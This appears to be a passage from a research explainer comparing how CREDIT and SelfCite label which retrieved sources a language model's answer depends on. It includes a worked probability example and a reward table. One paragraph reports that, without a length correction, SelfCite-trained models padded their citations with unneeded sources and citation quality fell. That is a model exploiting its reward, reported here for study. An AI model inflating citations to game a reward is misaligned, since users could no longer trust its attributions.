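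Retrieved sources often supply the same fact. In a benchmark that gives a model 15 candidate quotes per question, Yuan and colleagues found that for 52% of questions, at least two quotes supplied the same required fact. They also examined a benchmark whose makers used masking to decide which part of a page an answer depends on, then filtered out ambiguous cases. The benchmark kept 68% of the questions whose facts appeared once, but only 37% of those whose facts also appeared elsewhere. This is only a correlation, but it suggests that removal labels can also produce test sets with too few of the cases where removal is least reliable.

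### Dependence and internal reliance

The CREDIT researchers state that they measure dependence, not internal reliance. A source counts as non-influential if the model would give the same answer without it, even if the model used it. This labeling is useful when there is one source. If a model would say that Paris is the capital of France with or without a user's suggestion, naming "none" as its source tells the user that its agreement is independent of the suggestion.

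With two agreeing sources, however, the listener's answer depends on the supplied information. Removing both messages removes its only information about the day, so "none" is wrong even as a statement about dependence. The definition is about dependence on each source separately, but "none" is a claim about all of them together. The researchers don't use runs on combinations of sources for their labels, but they warn that users may take "none" as proof that the model answered from its own knowledge. Here, "none" would mislead users even though the test scores it as correct.

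An earlier method, Chuang, Cohen-Wang and colleagues' *SelfCite* (2025), avoids this problem by removing all the cited sources at once. It trains a model to cite sentences, using the reward

reward = log p(statement | only the cited sources) − log p(statement | all sources except the cited ones)

Suppose again that the listener gives "Thursday" a probability of 0.95 with one or both messages and 0.05 with neither. The two methods then rank the possible citations in opposite orders.

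| Sources named | SelfCite reward | Errors under CREDIT's definition |
|---|---|---|
| None | −2.94 | 0 |
| A only | 0 | 1 |
| A and B | 2.94 | 2 |

A different weakness of SelfCite's reward is that it doesn't discourage unnecessary citations. Adding C's irrelevant message to the citation would leave the reward at 2.94. Chuang and colleagues had to limit citation length and correct for it in training. Without that correction, citations became much longer and their quality on one benchmark fell below the starting model's. The researchers also judged quality by whether the cited text supports the statement, so their results don't show whether the model learned to name the sources it depended on.

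CREDIT could use the joint removal without this reward. If A and B are the only sources, removing both leaves just the question, and the pipeline already samples four answers to each training question without any sources. If at most one of those four answers is "Thursday", the last line could name both messages and say that either would have been enough.
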